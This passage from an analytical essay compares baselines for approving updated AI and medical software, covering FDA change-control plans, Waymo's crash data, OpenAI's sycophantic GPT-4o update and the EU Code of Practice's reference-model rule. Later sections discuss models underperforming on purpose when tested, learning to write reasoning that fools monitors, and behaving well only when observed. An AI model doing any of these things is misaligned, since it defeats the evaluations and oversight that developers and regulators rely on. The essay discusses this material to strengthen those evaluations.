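| 2 | 90 | 100, pass | 70, fail | 70, fail | 70, fail | 70, fail |
| 3 | 75 | 100, pass | 90, pass | 70, fail | 80, pass | 85, pass |
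| 4 | 85 | 100, pass | 105, pass | 70, fail | 80, fail | 90, pass |
| 5 | 110 | 100, fail | 120, pass | 70, fail | 80, fail | 95, fail |

The rules give different results every year. In year 2, only the frozen baseline allows software worse than the doctors working at that time. In year 3, only the ratchet rejects software that would do better than well-practised doctors would with the same patients. In year 5, only the rolling baseline allows a version worse than the doctors were at the start.

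### Who gains from each rule

A frozen baseline is easy to plan for, because a developer knows years ahead what rate it has to reach. But it becomes more lenient as the world gets safer, and developers who arrive late benefit most. A regulator who had frozen the baseline at the 2021 American traffic death rate would have accepted a car in 2025 that was 25% more dangerous than the traffic around it.

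Waymo labels its data files "2022benchmark", and its results for June 2026 still use the same published human benchmarks. From 2022 to 2025, the national road death rate fell by 18%. If the rate of human injury crashes in Waymo's cities fell by as much, Waymo's 82% reduction relative to human drivers would now be about 78%. That is still a large advantage, but if a rival claimed to be 10% safer than human drivers, an outdated baseline could account for the whole difference.

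A ratchet prevents the public from losing any improvement, but it can put whoever improves early at a disadvantage. If the hospital in the example had postponed its training until after buying the software, its best rate on record would still have been 100, and the year 3 version would have passed easily. A hospital that understood this might delay improvements or avoid measuring them.

A ratchet also makes a lucky result the permanent standard. NHTSA's estimates for Washington, D.C., show 3 road deaths in the first quarter of 2025 and 8 in the first quarter of 2026, so a local ratchet could easily set a target that nobody could meet again. It can also block cars that would save lives. The lowest full-year national death rate since 2014 is still that year's 1.08. A regulator who held to it in 2021 would have rejected a car with a rate of 1.10, even though that car would have been 20% safer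 than human drivers that year. Averaging over several years and adjusting for conditions would make a ratchet fairer.

A rolling baseline can excuse a general decline, and the company that caused the decline may benefit. In the example, the doctors get worse partly because of the software, which makes each new version easier to approve. Yet only the rolling baseline reflects the care patients would get from the doctors today. Refusing the software in year 5, at 110, would hurt people if the only alternative were the doctors, at 120, but the hospital could also keep the previous version, at 85, and retrain its doctors.

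A reconstructed baseline avoids rewarding the company for harm it caused, but it gives a lot of power to whoever builds the model used to estimate it. Even a reasonable model can be very wrong, as American road deaths show. From 2016 to 2019, the rate fell steadily from 1.19 to 1.11 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Extending that trend would have predicted about 1.06 for 2021, but the actual figure was 30% higher. Estimates based on similar places without the new system are safer, because an event like a pandemic would affect those places too, but the developer shouldn't choose them.

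A retained comparison group needs the least modelling, but the people in it may get worse care. In year 3, the software harms 75 patients per 100,000 and the comparison group's doctors harm 85, so keeping 10,000 patients in the group causes about one extra injury. That may be justified while it is unclear whether the software is safe for everyone else, but it is harder to justify afterwards. The Polish clinics had such a group, and their results suggest that its main weakness is that doctors who use the software on other days may no longer work as they did before. Assigning whole clinics at random to go without the software would avoid this, but it would take many clinics.

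If the group is too costly to keep for long, the hospital can run it for the first year or two and then rely on a reconstructed baseline. Publishing every result against both the original baseline and the current one would also help, because readers could see when the verdict depends on the choice of baseline. All of this requires good measurements from before the software arrived. A hospital that installs the software before measuring its doctors will have little to use except a rolling baseline, which is the rule most likely to favour the software's seller.

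## Rules for updating deployed AI software

When an AI system replaces an earlier version, its developer can run both on the same cases. Companies also replace software far more often than hospitals replace doctors, and they have a routine for it.

### How companies release a new version

The usual routine has four steps:

1. *Offline tests*: the developer runs the new version on stored cases and compares its results with the current version's.
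2. *Shadow run*: the new version receives the same live requests as the current one, but users see only the current version's answers.
3. *Staged release*: the developer sends a small share of users, perhaps 1%, to the new version, and raises the share if nothing goes wrong.
4. *Rollback*: if something does go wrong, the developer switches everyone back to the old version.

Software engineers worked this way before they released AI models. *Towards enterprise-ready AI deployments* (Muthusamy, Slominski and Ishakian, 2019) adapted the routine to models, whose mistakes are harder to predict because no programmer wrote their rules. It suggested using the new model's answer only when that model is very confident, and the old model's answer otherwise. The developer could lower the required confidence as evidence accumulated, and send unusual cases to a person. This works only if the new model's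 confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because answers that are confident but wrong would still be used.

A shadow run can't show how people would react to the new version. If a driverless car's new software would have braked earlier, the developer doesn't find out whether the car behind would have stopped in time. With a chatbot, the user's next message responds to what the old version wrote, so the developer can test the new version on only one reply at a time.

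A staged release is good at catching common failures but slow to catch rare ones. Suppose a medical chatbot answers a million questions a day and causes 8 harms per million, and an update doubles that rate. The company needs about 1.8 million answers from the new version for a 90% chance of detecting the increase. Collecting them takes six months if the new version gets 1% of the traffic, but two days if it gets all of it.

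About 14 extra people are hurt before the company has enough data, whether the release is full or staged, because the number depends on how many answers the new version gives, not how quickly it gives them. The staged release helps when harm takes time to discover. If each report takes a week to arrive, a full release hurts about 56 more people during that week, while a 1% release hurts fewer than one on average.

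Rollback can't undo any of this harm, and it requires the developer to have kept the old version in working order.

### When a better average hides new errors

Even a large and accurate test can mislead a developer who looks only at the totals. Suppose the old version makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases and the new one makes 800. The new version may have fixed 200 cases and broken none. But the totals would be the same if it had fixed 800 and broken 600:

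| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,400 | 600 |
| Old version wrong | 800 | 200 |

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called cases like these 600 *negative flips*, meaning cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Here they make up three-quarters of the new version's errors. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, there would be about 720 negative flips (8% of the 9,000 cases the old version got right), so the update in this example causes almost as many as switching to an unrelated product with the same accuracy would.

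It isn't obvious that negative flips matter if each case is a different patient and every error does equal harm. The update still spares 200 people, and no patient was entitled to have the old version's mistakes fall on someone else. Negative flips are more worrying if they fall mainly on one group, such as patients with a rare condition that the old version handled well.

Updates also hurt people who have learned where they can trust the old version. Suppose 900 of the old version's 1,000 errors are on blurred scans, and a radiologist has learned to check those carefully and accept the software's answers on clear ones. If the radiologist catches every error on a blurred scan, 100 errors reach patients. The new version makes only 800 errors, 400 on blurred scans and 400 on clear ones. But until the radiologist notices the change, 400 errors reach patients, four times as many as before.

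*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which people decided when to accept a simulated AI's recommendations and gradually learned when it tended to be wrong. An update that made the AI more accurate could still make the team perform worse if it introduced errors that people didn't expect. Bansal and colleagues measured an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 8,400/9,000, or 93%, in the table above. They also showed that developers can make a new version more compatible by penalising new errors more heavily in training, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

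Language models have the same problem. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi et al., 2025) compared code written by different models and found that GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing imports, where a program uses a library without loading it. Developers can reduce such losses. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) reduced negative flips by up to 40% when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1.

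Counting flips is harder for a language model, because it may answer the same question differently each time. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right, running it twice will produce about 250 negative flips even without an update. A developer should first run the old version twice to count its negative flips, and then worry only if the update produces more than that.

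A rule that banned every negative flip (a case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) would block nearly every improvement. It seems more sensible for the developer to count these flips, have someone read the most harmful ones, and tell regular users which kinds of case the new version handles less reliably.

### Approving medical updates in advance

By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*. Manufacturers generally lock the software after authorisation and normally have to apply to the agency again to make a significant change. A *predetermined change control plan* lets them get approval for specific changes in advance.

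The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), five years after it first proposed the idea. The current version is the FDA's August 2025 text, which recommends the same three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks fixed beforehand
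- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The plan can cover retraining on new data, support for new equipment and some changes in how the product is used, such as tuning it for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. Changes must stay within the product's intended use. The FDA gives hypothetical examples in the 2024 guidance:

| Product | Changes covered by its plan | Changes that need a new review |
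|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Fewer false alarms | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Feeding tube checker | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, had considered broader changes, such as extending a product's use from adults to children. The narrower scope makes sense because an agency can't easily judge in advance whether software will be safe for patients it has never been tested on.

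Under the 2024 guidance, the company should compare each new version with both the original and the last modified version to guard against bio-creep. In the alarm example, the company must show that false alarms have fallen significantly and that sensitivity is within a set margin of the original's.

But the original can change. When the company later applies for a change outside its plan, a product on the 510(k) route must be compared with the version the FDA cleared before any planned changes. Once the FDA clears the updated product, it can serve as a reference for other products. A company could in principle lose 2 points under one plan, get the updated product cleared, and lose 2 more under the next. The FDA doesn't intend to review the earlier changes again at that point, although it still has to judge the current product as a whole.

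In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, a company describes an update it made to Fibresolve, a product that helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same overall targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and to be non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients. The subgroup test is valuable because an overall target alone would let a product do worse for some patients as long as it did better for others.

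Regulators in other countries are moving in a similar direction. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), recommends that a changed product meet the plan's pass marks and still meet the performance requirements of the previously authorised version. The EU's AI Act exempts changes that the developer defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

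If a version fails its tests, the company should record the failure and not release that version. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable for a broken server, but a company that wants to release an update has an incentive to conclude that the cause was unrelated. Releasing a change that violates the plan can make the product illegal to sell.

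The FDA is less firm about what happens after release. It expects companies to monitor their products, but only asks them to consider whether they will have a way to roll back a bad update. It also asks them to consider whether they will rerun past patients' data on the new version and tell those patients if the result would be meaningfully different, which is the closest the guidance comes to addressing negative flips. Monitoring by companies is especially important because, according to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy.

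So far, few companies use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers could not identify why so few companies used them. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the company can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a proposal to add the same system to EU device law, notes that makers of innovative AI products often can't predict what they will need to change.

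### Why Waymo's crash record can't judge one release

The FDA can ask a company to test two versions of its software on the same X-rays, but no one can test two versions of a driverless car's software in exactly the same real traffic. Waymo's public crash figures mostly pool all its software releases, so they can't show whether the latest release is worse than the one before.

A bad release could go unnoticed in the overall figures for some time. Suppose cars running one drove 10 million miles and had injury crashes at twice Waymo's usual rate. They would have about 7 more injury crashes than expected, but Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82.1% to 81.5%.

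Waymo says it combines releases because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. Dividing them would indeed make it hard to detect a more dangerous release. At the current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a release that doubled the rate would need to drive about 21 million miles to give a 90% chance of detecting the increase. A release that raised the rate by 25% would need about 270 million miles, roughly as far as Waymo's cars had driven in total by June 2026. These figures assume that the old rate is known exactly and that the new release drives on equally dangerous streets.

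Waymo instead relies on tests before release. It checks each new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and how the service operates. It also maintains a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The crash record is then a check on whether this process has worked, and it gives good reason to trust the process but weaker reason to trust any particular release.

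Waymo's FAQ doesn't explain whether a new release must also be at least as safe as the last one. The company could compare the two directly by running both through the same simulated near-collisions and counting those that only the old one avoided. If it published that number with each major release, outsiders would have some evidence about the update long before crash data could provide any.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

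Tests before release can also miss a serious fault that users notice within days. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it much more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (OpenAI, April 2025) describes what happened, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) gives more detail.

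OpenAI had followed much of the usual routine. Its offline tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI also didn't measure sycophancy in any of the tests it used to decide whether to release the model. It released the update because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

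The A/B test was a poor safeguard because people often like being flattered. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company had thus trained the model partly to please users, then treated their approval as evidence that the training had worked. A larger A/B test would probably have increased OpenAI's mistaken confidence in the update.

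OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked, but by then the model, which had hundreds of millions of users, had been giving overly agreeable answers for a whole weekend.

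OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to what people notice when they use the model themselves.
- It would let some users volunteer to try a version before its general release.
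- It would announce updates more openly, including small ones.

Giving testers' impressions more weight will sometimes delay a good update, since people can find a new version odd just because it is new. But waiting a few days to find out what is bothering them does little harm. OpenAI's experts had noticed that something was wrong but couldn't say what, and no existing test could have identified the problem.

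### What people lose when a version disappears

OpenAI had the opposite problem four months later, in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they missed its personality. OpenAI quickly restored it for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but some of them protested again.

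The protests show that switching models has drawbacks for users that a comparison of the two models' answers leaves out. People have to relearn what the software is good at, and some lose something they had come to rely on for company. The protests don't show that GPT-4o was better or safer than its replacement, and some of what people missed may have been the agreeableness that OpenAI was trying to reduce.

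A developer can reduce these problems by giving notice and keeping the old version available for a while. This delay is easy to justify when the new version is merely better. But if the old version is hurting people, keeping it available prolongs the harm, and the people most attached to it may be the ones it is hurting.

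## Comparing a new general-purpose model with an earlier one

OpenAI learned of GPT-4o's flattery within days because millions of people could see it. But a developer has to judge before release whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and it has nothing like a crash record to consult. Developers therefore often argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one people already use.

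European rules give this argument a formal role. On 10 July 2025 the EU published a code of practice, written by independent experts, for companies that build general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

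That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) covers the most advanced models and their systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale harms specific to such models. Every company must examine at least four of these risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

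Before releasing a model, the company normally carries out a full assessment. It identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable under criteria it has already written down, and adds safeguards if they aren't. It also has independent evaluators test the model and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

### The reference and the newcomer

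Appendix 2 of the chapter reduces this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. A company can use a model as the reference for a particular risk on three conditions:

- The model has been through the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or it was already on the market when the chapter came out.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
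- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

As in the railway rules, a bad earlier model can't serve as the reference. The second condition also rules out most rivals' products. The chapter presumes that a company knows its own models well enough, but presumes this for a rival's model only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers set during training).

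The later model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks (quick standard tests) are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
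- There is no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The company must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement errors or missing information about the reference model.

The benchmarks in this comparison measure dangerous abilities, so a new model passes by scoring badly, unlike the candidates in most of the tests described so far. This makes careless testing more tempting, because a model given too little time or the wrong tools will seem less capable and therefore safer. A model might also underperform deliberately if it can tell it is being tested. The chapter requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what a model can do, which should help, but a company in a hurry has little reason to try hard.

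The result also depends heavily on what counts as a "negligible margin of error". Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference, and the company compares them on ten benchmarks with independent errors. With no allowance for error, the new model has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on all ten. The chance rises to 18% if the company ignores differences of up to one standard error, and to 79% if it ignores differences of up to two. But with an allowance of two standard errors, a model that was better by that amount on one benchmark would also pass about 40% of the time.

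The chapter doesn't specify how to reconcile this allowance with the wide safety margin. On the safer reading, the new model should score clearly below the reference, so that uncertainty counts against it, as in a non-inferiority trial. Few equally capable models would then qualify, but a much smaller one easily could.

Models also can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an internal model that was slightly more capable than Claude Mythos 5 overall but less capable in some areas. If each model scored higher than the other on some relevant benchmark, neither would count as similarly safe to the other. Because Appendix 2 treats each risk separately, a company could still use the comparison for biological weapons, for example, while carrying out a full assessment for cyberattacks.

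The last condition covers dangers that the benchmarks miss, but only if someone knows about the difference. OpenAI's release tests didn't measure sycophancy, so before the GPT-4o update the company could have truthfully said that it knew of no measured increase.

### What the company no longer has to do

For a similarly safe model, the company doesn't have to:

- have independent evaluators test it before release
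- give outside evaluators free access to it after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards
- publish a summary of its Model Report.

If the model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the Model Report updates otherwise required every six months for its most capable models. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its overall safety framework either.

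The company still has to identify the risks, use appropriate safeguards and report serious incidents. It must also explain in the Model Report how the two models meet each condition.

Siméon Campos, who founded the non-profit SaferAI, explained the purpose in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. Suppose Anthropic trains Opus and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku at the same time and plans to release all three. If it can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has very little extra to do for them. This is sensible because few evaluators are qualified to test for these risks, and they would learn more from studying Opus.

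The weakness is that the company itself decides that a model is similarly safe, and this decision removes the outside evaluators who might have disagreed. The AI Office can still check the company's decision. As Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. But officials must first notice a weak justification among everything else that companies send them.

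It would be better to let outside evaluators test a random sample of the models that companies exempt. If one in five of these models got a surprise evaluation, companies would have a reason to be careful with all of them, at a fifth of the cost of testing them all.

### Whether comparisons can form a chain

Suppose a company fully assesses model A and then releases model B as similarly safe. If it could then compare C with B, and D with C, small increases in danger could add up, as in bio-creep. The first condition seems to prevent this because it requires a fully assessed reference model, so C must be compared with A. If the company may disregard up to 2 points of extra capability, C can be at most 2 points above A, whereas comparing it with B could allow 4.

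"Seems to" is needed because the chapter never directly bans using a similarly safe model as a reference. A company might argue that B completed every part of the assessment that applied to it. But Appendix 2 elsewhere describes such models as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that they haven't completed it. The signatories also agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which a chain of lightly assessed models would defeat.

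The exception for models already on the market on 10 July 2025 is harder to defend, because a company can use one of these as a reference even if nobody put it through the full assessment. Some had been tested under their developers' own policies, but the exception doesn't require this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the AI Act.

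The exception should matter less each year. It doesn't cover a new model that scores materially higher than its reference, so a company can't use a model from early 2025 as the reference for a far more capable one today. It could still use one as the reference for a small, cheap model that has caught up with the best of early 2025. If the old model was more dangerous than anyone realised, the new model's danger would be underestimated too.

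A reference model can also lose its status, for example if a serious incident reveals a danger that the assessment missed. The company then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. American medical device law has no equivalent, and devices whose clearance traces back to a recalled device can stay on sale without a new review.

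Six months is a long time to leave a widely used model without the missing checks. Even before this deadline, other parts of the chapter require a company to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and to update the Model Report within a reasonable time if something undermines the case for the model's safety. But a company may not know whether the risks are acceptable until it has done the missing tests, so it should do those before the paperwork.

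Even with a fixed reference, standards could slip from one full assessment to the next. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and can revise them, provided it explains the change to the AI Office. If it loosens them slightly before each major model, every reference will be acceptable when assessed, but the last may be far more dangerous than the first. Martino Lena makes the related criticism that companies choose what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as choices.

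The chapter's chairs wanted the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply and to review the text regularly, perhaps every two years, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Detailed guidance has begun to appear on other provisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Appendix 2 needs similar guidance, especially on how wide the safety margin should be and how large an increase in capability can be and still count as "minor".

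METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a section on similarly safe models in its sample safety framework, which companies can use as a template. But outsiders can't easily tell how often companies use the provision for such models, because a company that uses it no longer has to publish the summary that might have revealed this.

### Three baselines for the same model

Appendix 2 compares a model with an earlier one that the company knows well. Developers also compare their models with what rivals have released, and with a world in which the model doesn't exist. The extra danger a model poses compared with an existing alternative is called *marginal risk*. The term is ambiguous because the alternative could be a textbook and a search engine, or a chatbot released last month.

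The choice can completely change how dangerous a model looks. Suppose a novice's yearly chance of making a biological weapon would be 6 in 10,000 with a new model's help:

| Baseline | Chance with the baseline | Increase from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools without advanced AI | 1 in 10,000 | 500% |
| The company's previous model | 4 in 10,000 | 50% |
| A rival's model already on sale | 5 in 10,000 | 20% |

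All three figures are correct. The first is relevant to whether advanced AI has made the world more dangerous, and the last is relevant to what would happen if this company alone withheld its model.

OpenAI uses the first kind of baseline, a frozen one, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Freezing the baseline makes sense here. If each model were instead compared with the last, and each made the work 10% easier, no single model might seem to give much help, although seven in a row would more than halve the difficulty.

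Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help. They scored about two and a half times as high as a group with only the internet. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed the company's stricter level of safeguards, so it applied them.

The Code is less clear about the baseline. It describes the risk from biological weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but it doesn't specify what to measure the reduction against. A company could compare its model with the world before advanced AI or with everything already on sale, and the two comparisons would often give different answers.

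Anthropic's policy in 2025 also relied on comparisons with its own earlier models. A new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was notably more capable than the last model that had received one. One sign was a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. Comparing with the last assessed model, rather than the last release, matters because smaller increases can add up. If each new model doubled effective compute, the second release after an assessment would reach the fourfold threshold.

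OpenAI used two baselines in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Its researchers first trained a version to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking. This version did worse than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level. It was slightly better at biology than some downloadable models from other developers but did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

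The comparison with o3 supports releasing gpt-oss only as far as OpenAI's assessment of o3 was right. o3 also had a safeguard that gpt-oss lacks, because OpenAI can change or switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

### When a rival releases something dangerous

Several developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without similar ones. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three largest developers approached the problem differently:

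- *OpenAI* (April 2025) may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.
- *Anthropic* (2025) might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.
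- *Google DeepMind* (February 2025) presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

Anthropic has since moved further from acting alone. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

The best argument for these clauses is that a safeguard may do little good once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, while its drawbacks remain. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses will also refuse some researchers who are developing vaccines. If an equally capable model without that restriction is free to download, the refusals mostly inconvenience honest people.

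Developers also worry about who would lead the field if the careful ones stopped. If a company that invests heavily in safety loses its customers to one that doesn't, the world may end up with worse models and less safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* indicates that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a leading AI company. These benefits may be real, but the company is badly placed to judge them because they are reasons to keep doing what it already wants to do.

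The objection is that every company can reason this way at once. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% if neither of two companies offers an unprotected model, and 3% if either or both do. Once the first company has released one, the second can truthfully argue that releasing its own has a marginal risk of zero. The first can then make the same argument for not withdrawing its model, even though the two companies together have tripled the chance of an attack.

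A small marginal risk shows only that one company couldn't reduce the danger much by acting alone. The danger may still be unacceptable, and the companies might be able to reduce it by acting together or under a common rule. A regulator with authority over both companies should therefore look at the 2 percentage points they add jointly.

How far standards could slide depends on the wording. If each company only had to be *about as* careful as its rivals, safeguards could weaken a little with every round, with no obvious limit. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the other developer prevents this, because no company that follows it can fall below the least careful one, but all of them could end up close to that level. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 80%, OpenAI could drop to 81% and still be more protective. The share of dangerous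 requests that got through would rise from 1% to 19%. OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, would have to prevent that, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

If a rival publishes its model's parameters, people will keep copies, so the change is permanent. But if the rival runs the model on its own servers, it might fix the safeguards next week, or a regulator might order it to. A company that had already weakened its own safeguards in response would then be the dangerous one, and the rival could use that to justify weakening its safeguards again. I would therefore limit these clauses to dangers that nobody can undo.

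At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that companies could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Neither that newsletter nor the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives an example of an exceptional circumstance. At a minimum, it would be useful for the company to show the AI Office its evidence about the rival's model before changing anything.

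The Code also has a rule that compares a model with its rivals. The chapter doesn't require a company to protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the downloadable model doesn't have to be acceptably safe, unlike a reference model under Appendix 2. One developer that published a very capable model could therefore release many others from their security duties.

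### "The last model was safe, so this one is"

Appendix 2 mostly supports an inference from a stronger model to a weaker one. Anthropic has made a similar inference about the danger of AI automating research. Its February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", according to METR (2026). A company launching its most capable model yet has to reason from a weaker model to a stronger one, which is much harder to justify.

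A clean record is weak evidence when the harm is rare. Suppose companies had run twenty advanced models for a year each without a catastrophe. By the calculation RAND used for road deaths, this would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.15 catastrophes per model per year (3/20). Even a much lower rate would be unacceptable. The record would also cover only the old models, and the new one might be able to do things they couldn't.

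Small improvements can matter a great deal when an attack has many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time, and one failure ruins the plan, the plan succeeds 11% of the time. At 85% per step, it succeeds 20% of the time, so a 5-point gain on a benchmark of single steps would nearly double the chance of success.

Anthropic's assessments have become less reassuring as its models have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low, but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic wrote a separate report for Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in March 2026. In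 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating.

Even if a rating of "low" is right for one model, it may be wrong for the next. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, its successor doesn't inherit that safety by being similar in every other way. The evidence a company needs for the new model depends on why the old one was safe:

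| Why the last model was safe | What the company must show about the next one |
|---|---|
| It lacked a dangerous ability | The new model still lacks it, even when experts try hard to draw it out |
| Safeguards stopped people from misusing it | The safeguards work as well on the new model |
| Monitoring would have caught it misbehaving | The new model can't evade the monitoring more easily |
| It had no tendency to cause harm | Fresh evidence about the new model's behaviour and training |

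The third row can fail even if the monitoring software stays the same. Some monitoring relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If developers grade that reasoning during training, the model may learn to write what scores well, which makes the monitor less reliable. Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report covers grading pressure on the models' reasoning and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Two models with the same benchmark scores could differ in these ways.

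The last row is the hardest to satisfy because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of being observed. A long record of good behaviour by its predecessor helps a little if the company trained both models in nearly the same way, but less if the new model is better at recognising tests.

The Code already provides a place to deal with this in each Model Report, where the company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. If the case rests on limited capability, one of those conditions is a more capable model, which is usually what the company plans to release next.

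## When an absolute limit should override the comparison

A new system can be safer than the one it replaces and still be too dangerous to use. But refusing it may leave people with something worse, so a regulator who wants to apply a fixed limit needs a specific reason. There are at least six such reasons, and each faces a serious objection.

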